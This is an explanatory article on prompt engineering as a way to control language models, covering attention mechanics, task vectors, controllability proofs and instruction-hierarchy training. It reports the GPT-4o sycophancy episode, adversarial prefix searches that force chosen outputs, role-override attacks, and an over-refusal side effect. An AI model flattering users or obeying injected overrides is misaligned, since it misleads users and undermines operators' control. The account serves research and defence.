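# Prompt engineering as a way to control language models: what it does well, where it breaks and what it costs the people who use it

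## What a prompt is, and the other ways to control a language model

Prompt engineering means writing, testing and revising the text that a language model receives to get a desired behaviour without changing the model itself. Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, take in text and produce more text. People who build products on them use prompts to set the tone of replies, specify a format, rule out subjects or supply facts that the model lacks. The main alternatives for most of these tasks are fine-tuning, which trains the model further, and activation steering, which changes the model's internal numbers while it runs. How useful prompting is depends partly on how well these alternatives work.

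### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens are mostly whole words, while words in other languages tend to break into smaller pieces (the German *Energieinhalt* takes three). The model takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the sequence "So long and thanks for" gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The software picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. This repeats until the model generates a special token that marks the end of the reply.

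Everything a chatbot writes comes out of this loop, answers included. Training text contains a great many questions followed by their answers, so after a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species* the token "Charles" becomes very probable, and after "Charles", "Darwin". Mei, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models*, give the standard formula:

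$$P_\theta(Y \mid C) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, C)$$

Here $C$ is the prompt, $Y$ is the reply, and $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the reply. The probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. The subscript $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. Llama 3.1 405B, an openly released model, has 405 billion of them.

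The formula leaves out a third set of numbers, the activations, which the model computes on the way from the prompt to the probabilities. Each token enters the model as a list of numbers and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the list using the weights and the other tokens' lists. GPT-3, the 175-billion-weight model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 96 layers and keeps 12,288 numbers per token, so the layer outputs alone come to more than a million activations per token. The weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, but the model computes new activations for each new prompt.

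A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, or a few pages of text. GPT-4.1, from 2025, can take in 1,047,576, according to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026).

### The parts of a prompt

A prompt, in the broad sense, is all the text the model receives before it answers, and someone other than the user usually wrote most of it. In everyday speech the word means only what the user types, but the broader sense is more useful.

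The system prompt comes first. It contains standing instructions that the developer or operator of a product places before the conversation and that the user normally does not see. It can be one sentence asking for concise and correct answers, or it can be much longer. In an earlier draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin put the system prompt of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 at 1,700 words. It covers answer length, bullet-point formatting, the right tone for emotional conversations, and a ban on information that could help make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The user's message follows the system prompt. As the conversation goes on, the prompt also includes all the earlier messages and replies, which are the model's only record of what it has already written.

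Developers often add worked examples of the task to a prompt, which is called few-shot prompting. A prompt with instructions and no examples is called zero-shot. Jurafsky and Martin cite experiments in which examples improved results even when their answers were wrong, and they conclude that examples mainly show the model what the task is and what form the output should take. They also report that each additional example helps less, and that models tend to copy the examples too closely when there are too many.

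Software can also add material to the prompt. A company's help-desk assistant might search the company's manuals for each question and paste the most relevant passages into the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. When a model acts as an agent, calling other programs to search the web or run code, the prompt also includes descriptions of those programs and the results of every call.

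All these parts reach the model as one sequence of tokens. The markers that show where the system prompt ends and the user's message begins are also tokens, and whether the model gives one part priority over the other depends on its training. A prompt does not change the model's weights. The model adapts to the instructions and examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning, but only for that conversation.

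### How prompting became a method of control

Before about 2019, getting a language model to do a job meant training it for that job. A team collected thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, trained the model on them, and started again for the next task. The alternative is to type in the question, append something like "the answer is", and let the model continue. Jurafsky and Martin date this method to work by Alec Radford and colleagues in 2019. It barely worked at first, and the 2019 model got 4% on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge.

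Larger models made prompting practical. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3 on more than two dozen language datasets without changing any weights. They compared an instruction alone, an instruction with one example, and as many examples as the context window would hold, typically 10 to 100. Accuracy on the trivia test TriviaQA was 64.3%, 68.0% and 71.2% respectively. The last figure beat the best fine-tuned models that also had no documents to consult. Examples helped large models more than small ones, but GPT-3 did poorly on some tests of inference and reading comprehension however many examples it got.

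GPT-3 continued patterns well but was bad at following instructions. When early users asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it could reply with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. That is a reasonable continuation of the text, since lists of such requests exist. To make GPT-3 follow instructions better, OpenAI fine-tuned it using people's judgements of which of its outputs were better, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The resulting InstructGPT models had the same architecture but followed explicit constraints in instructions more reliably. Afridi and colleagues say that users went from showing the model a pattern to telling an assistant what they want. The plain-language requests that most people now write as prompts therefore depend on fine-tuning that someone else has already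 done.

Advice about how to word prompts can also go out of date. One of the best-known tricks was to add "Let's think step by step", which led models to write out intermediate steps before answering. According to figures collected by Mei and colleagues, it raised accuracy on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, from 17.7% to 78.7%. Developers now train models to write out such steps by default, so the phrase is mostly unnecessary.

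In 2025 the vocabulary shifted again, to "context engineering". Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* presents it as the successor to prompt engineering, with developers spending less time looking for the right phrases and more time deciding which tokens should be in the context window. The shift happened because an agent that works for hours keeps producing search results, error messages and file contents. Any of these might matter at the next step, but they do not all fit in the window. A model also recalls information less accurately as the window fills. Anthropic attributes this partly to the architecture, which relates every token to every other, so that $n$ tokens make $n^2$ pairs, and partly to training text in which short sequences are more common than long ones. It recommends using the smallest set of informative tokens that gets the job done. Developers can do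 this by summarising a long conversation and restarting from the summary, keeping notes in files outside the window, or handing a search to a second agent that returns only a digest of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens.

Mei and colleagues turn the idea into an optimisation problem. They treat the prompt as something that a set of functions $\mathcal{F}$ assembles afresh for each task $\tau$, out of instructions, retrieved knowledge, tool descriptions, memory, the current state of affairs and the user's request. The aim is to find the functions that give the best replies on average:

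$$\mathcal{F}^* = \arg\max_{\mathcal{F}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{T}}\big[\mathrm{Reward}\big(P_\theta(Y \mid C_{\mathcal{F}}(\tau)),\, Y^*_\tau\big)\big], \qquad |C| \le L_{\max}$$

$Y^*_\tau$ is the ideal answer to the task, and $L_{\max}$ is the length of the context window. The paper contrasts this with an older prompt engineering that worked on a single fixed string. The contrast seems a little overdrawn, because by the paper's own definition the assembly ends with formatting the pieces and joining them, so the model still receives one string and $\theta$ is still unchanged. The real change is that a program now assembles much of the string, differently each time, and nobody proofreads the result. In the broad sense of "prompt", context engineering is prompt engineering at a larger scale.

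### Three places to intervene

Someone who dislikes what a model writes can change the prompt $C$, the weights $\theta$, or the activations the model computes from them. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares changing the prompt to moving the starting point of a path, changing the weights to reshaping the landscape it crosses, and changing the activations to deflecting it on the way.

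| Method | What it changes | Access it needs | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input text | A chat window or programming interface | Delete or rewrite the words |
| Fine-tuning | The weights | The weights themselves, or a provider that sells training as a service; also data and computing power | Go back to a saved copy of the old weights |
| Activation steering | The activations, during each run | The running model's internals | Stop adding the vector |

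The choice of method often depends on how much access a person has to the model. The makers of closed models let customers send any prompt and get text back, and some also sell fine-tuning as a service, but they don't give customers access to the weights or activations. Steering is therefore mostly available to a model's developer and to people who run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It usually works by adding a steering vector, a direction that represents some trait, to the activations. A number called the steering factor sets how strongly the vector is applied.

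Ostermann and colleagues say that fine-tuning is hard to reverse and that prompting and steering are easy to reverse, but both claims need some qualification. A developer who has kept the old weights can restore them in full, but it is hard to remove one unwanted change while keeping the others made in the same training. Some forms of fine-tuning that need less compute avoid this problem by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on, which the developer can detach. Prompting and steering can also have effects that last after they are removed. If an operator deletes an instruction or turns off steering in the middle of a conversation, the replies the model has already written stay in the context window and influence later ones.

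### Four yardsticks

Four measures matter most when comparing methods this different. Efficacy is how far a method moves the behaviour in the intended direction. Side effects are unwanted changes in fluency, relevance, ability or safety. Reliability is how steadily the effect holds across topics, phrasings and the length of a conversation. Effort is the work a method requires, both from the engineer who sets it up and from the user who lives with the result, who are seldom the same person. Ostermann and colleagues use a longer list of eight criteria, including how much data a method needs and whether several adaptations combine well. They don't rate the usability of steering because there is too little research on it.

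On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was markedly sycophantic. It flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI first changed the system prompt. In *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who blamed unintended effects of the system message used at launch, which had told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences. On April 28 OpenAI began to withdraw the whole update, and in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* it promised changes to its training techniques as well as to its system prompts. Steering would have been a third option. Ostermann and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which it raised or lowered sycophancy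 about as effectively as fine-tuning did.

Suppose an engineer wants an assistant to be less deferential, so she adds a line to the system prompt telling the model to point out the user's mistakes. To measure efficacy, she could write a hundred messages in which a user confidently states something false, and count the replies that correct it. But an instruction to find fault with everything would score a hundred out of a hundred, so she also needs to check for side effects. She could write another hundred messages in which the user is right and count the objections that the model now invents, then run some ordinary tasks to check that the answers have not become curt or worse in substance. To measure reliability, she would see how much the score changes between medical and historical claims, between polite and angry users, and when the false statement comes late in a long conversation. An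 average of 80 could mean 80 in every case, or nearly 100 on history and 60 on medicine, where correcting mistakes matters most.

She spends an afternoon writing and testing, whereas fine-tuning would take data and computing power. The users' effort is easier to overlook. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, and OpenAI conceded that a single default could not suit them all. Anyone who finds the new manner too blunt, or still too soft, has to work out what to ask for instead and type it in.

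## How a prompt changes what the model computes

Suppose the engineer's system prompt contains the line "Point out the user's mistakes", and a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The line changes the model's activations but not its weights. It can do this only through attention, the step in each layer where tokens take in information from other tokens.

### Attention as the route of control

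Every layer has several attention heads that work side by side. For each token, a head multiplies the token's list of numbers by three weight matrices and gets three new lists: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the current token $i$ with the key of each token $j$ up to that point. The better the match, the larger the share of attention $A_{ij}$ that token $j$ receives:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad t_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

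Here $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d$ is the length of a query. The shares add up to 1, so the head's output $t_i$ is a weighted average of the values. The layer adds the outputs of all its heads to the token's list of numbers. A small neural network, the MLP, then processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

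When the model is about to answer the Sydney message, some heads at the final position can give part of their attention to "Point out" and "mistakes". The values of those tokens then enter the average, which changes the MLP's input and makes a token such as "Actually" more probable. This happens again at every step, because each token of the reply has its own query, and the heads can attend to the reply so far as well as the instruction.

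Chatbots use a causal mask, so each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. According to a proof in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026), this means that the activations at the prompt's positions depend only on the prompt, and that the prompt affects later text only through the keys and values it leaves in each layer. The line about mistakes leaves the same keys and values whether the user goes on to write about Sydney or about tax law. Only the amount of attention that later tokens give them varies. The mask also means that an instruction can change how the model processes a document only if it comes before the document, since an instruction placed afterward can only change what comes next.

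### Induction heads

The formula allows almost any flow of information, so it doesn't determine what the heads of a trained model do. The behavior researchers understand best is copying. If a text contains "The cat sat on the mat" and later "The cat", certain heads raise the probability that "sat" comes next. These are called induction heads, after the inductive inference that what followed a token before will probably follow it again.

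*Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) explains that the circuit uses two heads in different layers. The first head adds information to each token about the token before it, so "sat" is marked as following "cat". When "cat" appears again, its query in the second head matches that information, so the head attends to "sat" and makes it more probable as the next token. The rule doesn't depend on the specific tokens, so it also works for a made-up name that never occurred in training.

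*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) made the bolder claim that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, in large models as well as small ones. Part of the evidence was that the heads and in-context learning tend to appear together, but this could have another cause. Later experiments tested the heads' role by removing them. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the output of every induction head to zero while models predicted artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance. A 3-billion-weight model did much worse than it had with the heads intact, but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other, randomly chosen heads made little or no difference.

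That is good causal evidence for pattern completion. It is weaker evidence about instructions, since "Point out the user's mistakes" gives the model no earlier correction to copy. Theoretical work has also concentrated on simple copying. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves that when a simplified transformer is trained on a minimal copying task, its weights move within only 19 dimensions, and finds in experiments that three of these account for the induction head. The time until the head appears grows with the square of the context length.

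### Task vectors and function vectors

A few-shot prompt for antonyms might read "hot → cold, tall → short, wet →". The answer, "dry", isn't in the prompt, so the model can't copy it and has to work out the task and apply it. In 2023, two groups found that they could extract something like the task from the model.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, concluded that the model compresses the examples in a prompt into a single vector, which directs how it handles the query. To test this with antonyms, a researcher records the activations at the last arrow of a prompt of example pairs, then runs the model on "big →" with no examples, replacing the arrow's activations with the recorded ones. If the model now answers "small", the vector encoded the task. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) collected such a vector from 100 prompts of 60 examples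 each and chose the layer by testing the vector in each one on 100 queries.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads responsible. They recorded each head's average output on prompts with correct examples, then shuffled the answers so the examples no longer showed the task. In the shuffled prompts, they replaced one head's output at a time with its recorded average and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. A few heads accounted for much of the effect. The sum of their average outputs is the function vector, and adding it to the activations made models perform the task even in ordinary prose unlike the original examples. Adding two function vectors sometimes produced a combined task.

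Later work qualified these findings. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), vectors worked mainly when researchers took them from particular tokens, such as the colon just before an answer, and the function-vector method failed to induce tasks in Google's Gemma 3 models. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the preceding examples, which would make it closer to a blend of cases than to an abstract rule. Still, the vectors seem to be more than a product of one search procedure, since *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) recovers them in two models from how attention heads' outputs deviate from their expected average.

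*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful follow-up for prompt writers because it compares examples with instructions. The study used 50 datasets of simple tasks and extracted function vectors from instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". Adding these vectors to models that received no instruction raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best cases. Instructions and examples relied on mostly different attention heads. Of the top 20 heads for each, only seven were the same in the 3-billion-weight Llama models and four in the 8-billion-weight ones.

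This may explain why prompts with both an instruction and examples often beat prompts with only one. Adding the instruction and example vectors together usually worked better than adding either alone. But Davidson and colleagues note that for some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the gain came from a larger added vector rather than extra information. The tasks also had very short answers. The results don't show whether a request for a warmer tone or a less deferential manner has an equally compact vector, which matters for activation steering.

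### Working out which task is meant

A common explanation of in-context learning is that the model infers what kind of document it is continuing. Training documents are coherent, so a list of capitals continues as a list of capitals, and a model must pick up a document's hidden theme to predict the next token well. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) calls this theme a latent concept. On this account, a few-shot prompt works because its examples also share a concept, so the model has to identify the task rather than learn it from scratch.

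Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic. For two candidate tasks $T_1$ and $T_2$ and examples $e_1, \dots, e_n$ that are independent once the task is fixed,

$$\frac{P(T_1 \mid e_1,\dots,e_n)}{P(T_2 \mid e_1,\dots,e_n)} = \frac{P(T_1)}{P(T_2)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(e_i \mid T_1)}{P(e_i \mid T_2)}$$

Suppose a prompt pairs countries with cities, and its writer wants the largest city in each country. The numbers in this example are illustrative rather than measured in a model. Lists of capitals are more common in training text, so the prior odds of the largest-city task are 1 to 9. The first example is "Australia → Sydney". A list of largest cities would contain that line with probability 0.9, and a list of capitals with probability 0.3, because people often mistake Sydney for the capital. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3 in favor of the largest-city task. "Turkey → Istanbul" and "Canada → Toronto"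 can have the same ratio. The last column gives the probability that the model answers "Auckland" for New Zealand, if the largest-city task produces that answer with probability 0.9 and the capital task with probability 0.3.

| Examples (illustrative) | Odds, largest city to capital | Probability of the largest-city task | Probability of answering "Auckland" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% | 36% |
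| 1 | 1 to 3 | 25% | 45% |
| 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 10 | 6,561 to 1 | 99.98% | 90% |

The first three examples raise the chance of the right answer by 39 percentage points and the next seven by only 15, which fits the earlier observation that each additional example helps less. How much an example helps depends on which other tasks it rules out. "France → Paris" has a likelihood ratio of 1, since Paris is both the capital and the largest city, so ten such examples would leave the odds at 1 to 9. If the instruction "Give the largest city" had a ratio of 1,000, it would bring the odds to about 111 to 1 by itself, more than six Sydney-style examples would. The account also fits the finding that examples can help even when their answers are wrong, because they are still evidence of which task is meant.

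Xie and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial dataset whose documents were designed to have hidden concepts. Models trained on it learned in context, and larger models did so better even when they were no better at predicting the training text. Both transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network without attention, learned in context, so attention may not be essential.

Real models deviate from the textbook Bayesian calculation. That calculation multiplies probabilities, so the order of examples shouldn't matter, but it changed the results even in this artificial setting. *AutoElicit* (2024) also cites a 2024 finding that language models violate another condition of Bayesian reasoning. When the order of items carries no information, a Bayesian forecast shouldn't be expected to drift in a particular direction as more items arrive, because any predictable change would already be included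 in the forecast. The Bayesian account is better as a guide to choosing examples than as a literal description of what a model computes.

The Bayesian account also suggests a limit to prompting. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) treats a trained network as a Bayesian predictor over the tasks in its training data, and a prompt as evidence. It derives conditions under which the best possible performance on a target task requires changing the weights, whatever the prompt. The simplest way this could happen is if the prior odds of a task are zero, because they are still zero after ten examples, as the table shows.

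### Context as a temporary change to the weights

Another way to describe a prompt's effect starts from the arithmetic of a single layer. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that running a layer with a context gives the same output as running it without the context and with slightly different weights. Let $a(C,x)$ be the output of attention for token $x$ when the context $C$ is present, $a(x)$ the output when it is absent, and $W$ the first weight matrix of the MLP. The equivalent change to $W$ is

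$$\Delta_x W = \frac{\big(W\,\delta\big)\,a(x)^{\top}}{\lVert a(x)\rVert^2}, \qquad \delta = a(C,x) - a(x)$$

We can check the formula by multiplying $W + \Delta_x W$ by $a(x)$. The factor $a(x)^{\top}a(x)$ cancels the denominator and leaves $W a(x) + W\delta = W a(C,x)$, exactly what the MLP would have received with the context. For example, if $W$ is the identity matrix, $a(x) = (2, 0)$ and $a(C,x) = (2, 1)$, then the only nonzero entry of $\Delta_x W$ is 0.5 in the lower left corner, and the new matrix turns $(2, 0)$ into $(2, 1)$.

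The change has rank 1, meaning it is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, so it affects only inputs with a component along $a(x)$. Many other matrices would produce the same output, and the formula gives the smallest. The formula requires $a(x)$ to be nonzero, and this simple form omits the connections that carry a token's numbers around each sublayer. The full version includes them, covers a stack of layers, and has an update that includes a vector as well as a matrix. Dherin and colleagues note that the vector resembles those used in steering.

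The theorem shows only that the output would be the same if the computer made this weight change, which it never does. The theorem also holds for an untrained network and for a prompt that contains no task, so it can't by itself explain why good prompts help. The paper also describes successive context tokens as steps of gradient descent, the usual training method, but that can't by itself explain it either because, as Dherin and colleagues acknowledge, any sequence of additive updates can take that form.

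The evidence for real learning comes from narrower cases. The implicit update equals one step of gradient descent on squared error when the model has a simplified kind of attention and suitably chosen weights. In experiments with small transformers trained on linear regression, the implicit updates reduced the error much as fine-tuning on the same examples did, and pointed in similar directions. Nobody has shown either result for a system prompt in a commercial chatbot.

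The equivalent weight change $\Delta_x W$ depends on the token $x$, so it is different at every position, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all inputs. Dherin and colleagues tried to replace a context with a single fixed change, which they call a thought patch, but it is only an approximation. They fitted it on up to 100 queries in a one-layer model, and its error on new queries fell as the number of fitting queries rose.

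### What some prompt can make a model say

Control theory is the branch of engineering that studies how inputs can drive a system into a desired state. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, applied it to prompts. They start with a fixed piece of text $x_0$ and ask which outputs $y$ a model will produce if someone may put up to $k$ tokens of their choice in front of it. Those outputs form the reachable set $R^k(x_0)$. A model is $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable on a dataset if

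$$\Pr\big[\,y \notin R^k(x_0)\,\big] \le \epsilon$$

for pairs $(x_0, y)$ drawn from it. With $k = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.03$, for example, a prefix of at most ten tokens exists for at least 97% of the pairs.

Their experiments used three open models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, and text from Wikipedia. The target was always a single next token. They used a greedy search for prefixes of up to three tokens. For prefixes of four to ten tokens, they used greedy coordinate gradient, an algorithm that uses the model's gradients to choose which tokens to swap. In a test with 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens, the search found a prefix that produced the true next token for over 97% of the passages in all three models. When the target was one of the 75 tokens to which a model gave the highest probability after a passage, the search succeeded over 85% of the time.

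They then drew targets evenly from the whole range, from the most to the least likely token. In Falcon-7b, the search succeeded for 46% of them. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with a prefix of four tokens or fewer, and among the targets the search reached, unlikely tokens didn't need longer prefixes than likely ones. These percentages are lower bounds, since a failed search doesn't prove that no prefix exists. Bhargava and colleagues also proved an upper limit on how much a prefix can correct the output of a single attention layer. If the existing text pushes the output too far from the target, no prefix of $k$ tokens can correct it. The distance that a prefix can correct grows in proportion to $k$.

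These results don't show that a person could find the prefix. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so there are about $10^{48}$ possible ten-token prefixes, and the search could use meaningless ones. It also needed access to the model's internals, which customers of closed models don't have. Each passage and target required a new search. Writing a system prompt is much harder, because the same words must work for every message users send and must produce whole replies rather than one token.

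Prompt writers are limited partly by having to use words, as a counting argument in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) shows. Suppose the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, the user sends one token, and the model replies with one. There are $V^V$ ways to assign replies to messages, but a one-token system prompt can select at most $V$ of them. The paper compares this with a soft prompt, which replaces the numbers that represent the prompt's tokens with freely chosen ones that need not match any word. It constructs a transformer in which a single soft token can select any of the $V^V$ assignments.

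Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the search for one text prompt that works for a whole task. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, they proved that deciding whether a good enough prompt of reasonable length exists is NP-complete, and that finding the best one is NP-hard. No known method solves either problem quickly in every case. These are worst-case results, so particular prompts can still be easy to find.

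They also derived a bound on how many test examples it takes to trust a prompt's score. The bound covers every prompt up to a given length, so it holds even for a prompt chosen because it did well on those examples. For prompts of 100 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 and a margin of 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, it requires about 890,000 examples. If the engineer writes her prompt before she sees the test set, a standard bound requires about 185. The first figure is far too pessimistic for practical use, but it shows why a prompt tuned on a hundred messages needs to be tested on a hundred new ones.

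### What a prompt cannot add

The main result of Petrov and colleagues concerns a fixed, already trained model. When a prefix comes before a text, it takes some of the attention that the text's tokens would otherwise give each other. If $\alpha_i$ is the share it takes at position $i$, then for a prefix of one token

$$A'_{ij} = (1-\alpha_i)\,A_{ij}, \qquad t'_i = \alpha_i\, v_{\text{prefix}} + (1-\alpha_i)\, t_i$$

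Suppose a token's attention in one head is split 60%, 30% and 10% among three earlier tokens. Adding a prefix that takes half of the attention reduces these shares to 30%, 15% and 5%. The first token still gets twice as much as the second, whatever the prefix is. The prefix moves the head's output towards one fixed vector, the prefix's value. A longer prefix can move the output in more directions, but it doesn't change the ratios. Fine-tuning can change them because it changes the matrices that produce the queries and keys.

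Petrov and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. Fine-tuning the model to sort in descending order gave 85% accuracy, but prefix-tuning it for the same task gave 0%. Prefix-tuning lets the experimenter choose the prefix's numbers freely in every layer, so it is at least as powerful as any text prompt of the same length.

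A second model was trained on a random mix of four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to every digit and adding two to every digit. Without a prefix, nothing in the input indicated which task to perform. With a suitable prefix, the model reached at least 90% accuracy on each. A third model, with 40 layers, had learned the same four tasks. With a prefix, it could also sort a sequence and then add one to each element with 93% accuracy, though its training had not included that combination. But no prefix the researchers trained could make it replace each digit with the number of times that digit occurs. Accuracy was 1%, although a model designed for this task can do it with two layers.

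Petrov and colleagues conclude that a prompt can bring out or combine a model's existing skills but cannot add one that needs new attention patterns. In large models, this seems to be a tendency rather than a strict rule. The attention ratios stay fixed only if the layer's inputs do, and in a deep model the prefix has already changed the inputs to the second layer. Attention there can shift, though Petrov and colleagues show that it does so in more restricted ways than under fine-tuning. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that longer prefixes move a model further from its original attention pattern, and questions whether fixed attention is why prefix-tuning performs poorly.

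Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved that prompting is Turing complete, meaning that there is a single transformer that can compute anything a computer can, given the right prompt. In their construction, the prompt is a program for a simple machine with two tapes. Each instruction tells the machine to move along a tape, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction depending on the symbol, or halt. The transformer carries out the program one instruction at a time and writes each step into its output, so that it can reconstruct the machine's state. A function that takes $t$ steps on an ordinary Turing machine needs on the order of $t \log t$ written steps.

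The two results are compatible because they concern different models. Qiu and colleagues prove that some transformer exists for which prompts are enough, using weights they designed to interpret programs. Petrov and colleagues study what a prefix can add to a model whose weights came from training. The designed model needs no new skill to run a new program because it only has to combine moves, writes and jumps that it can already perform, whereas the small sorting model had one skill and no interpreter.

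The proof of Turing completeness also assumes conditions that real systems don't meet: exact arithmetic, output of unlimited length, and attention that goes entirely to the best match. Without the written steps, transformers of this kind can't even tell whether a string of digits contains an odd number of 1s.

Yu and colleagues prove that, for some sets of questions, no transformer can give every possible set of answers accurately with a prompt of reasonable length. This seems to directly contradict the earlier proof. They say that the settings differ, since the earlier proof uses a specially constructed transformer. The form of attention probably explains much of the difference between the results. In an ordinary transformer, each token's share of attention shrinks as the prompt grows. Their argument relies on this dilution, which makes the outputs for two different questions more and more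 alike as the prompt gets longer.

Because of the same dilution, they warn against prompts that are much shorter or much longer than the answer. A much shorter prompt has less effect on later parts of the answer. With a much longer one, the model may give the same answer to every question of the same length that ends in the same token. They recommend keeping the prompt's length in proportion to the answer's, which goes further than the proofs do. The lengths at which these effects appear depend on the model and could lie well beyond its context window, and chatbots with system prompts of 1,700 words still give different answers to different short questions.

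A large commercial model falls between the little sorter and the designed interpreter. It has seen far more than four tasks and can write out intermediate steps, so it can combine a very large set of things. No theorem establishes where that set ends for a particular model. When the engineer's tenth wording fails, she can't tell from the failure whether the model lacks the skill or she hasn't found the right words. Adding examples or asking the model to work in steps takes her a few minutes, and if either works, the model already had the skill.

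## What happens when instructions conflict, accumulate or age

A model may not follow an instruction such as "Point out the user's mistakes", even when it has the skill and the instruction is well worded. The user may write "Don't correct me, just draft the email". The system prompt may contain twenty other rules, and after an hour of conversation the instruction is thousands of tokens behind the latest message. The software doesn't force the model to obey. The instruction makes some replies more probable, and other text in the prompt can make them less probable again.

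### How developers train models to rank instructions

A language model has to learn in training to rank some instructions above others, whereas an operating system enforces the separation between privileged and ordinary commands in code. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to prioritize the system prompt over the user's message, and the user's message over text returned by tools such as web search.

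The model had to learn to prioritize higher-ranked instructions without learning to ignore users. If a system prompt sets up a car dealer's chatbot and the user asks for Spanish, the model should answer in Spanish, because the two instructions are compatible. If the user tells the chatbot to become a gardening helper, it should not comply. To teach the model to follow compatible instructions, the researchers split requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces placed at different ranks. They then trained the model to reply as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if the lower-ranked one were absent, or to refuse if that was impossible.

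The trained model resisted attacks better on all the main tests, by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training. It also refused more often on two sets of harmless requests designed to be hard cases. Wallace and colleagues compared the training with simply explaining the ranking in the system prompt, and the training worked far better. Apparently, a system prompt can't add much to the authority that the model has been trained to give it.

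OpenAI's ranking now has a separate level for developers who build on its models. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the order as system, developer, user, tool, and define it as a procedure. It starts with the set $\mathcal{B}_0$ of all possible replies and goes through the roles from the top. If $\mathcal{C}_i$ is the set of replies that role $i$'s instructions allow, then

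$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases} \mathcal{B}_{i-1} \cap \mathcal{C}_i & \text{if this set is not empty} \\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the developer requires English and the user asks for a reply in French in under 50 words. A reply can't meet both language requirements, so the request for French is dropped. Read literally, the formula would also discard the word limit, because it too came from the user. Applying the rule to each instruction separately makes more sense. The formula also assumes that a reply either satisfies an instruction or doesn't, which suits "answer in English" better than "be less deferential".

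To train GPT-5-Mini on this policy, Guo and colleagues had a second model write conflicting messages and revise them in response to the first model's successes and failures. Short programs graded the replies. Average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and the model's score against people trying by hand to break the ranking rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. Its score on conflicts between system and developer instructions stayed at 86%. The training had small side effects. The model's win rate in chat against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of how well users would like its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

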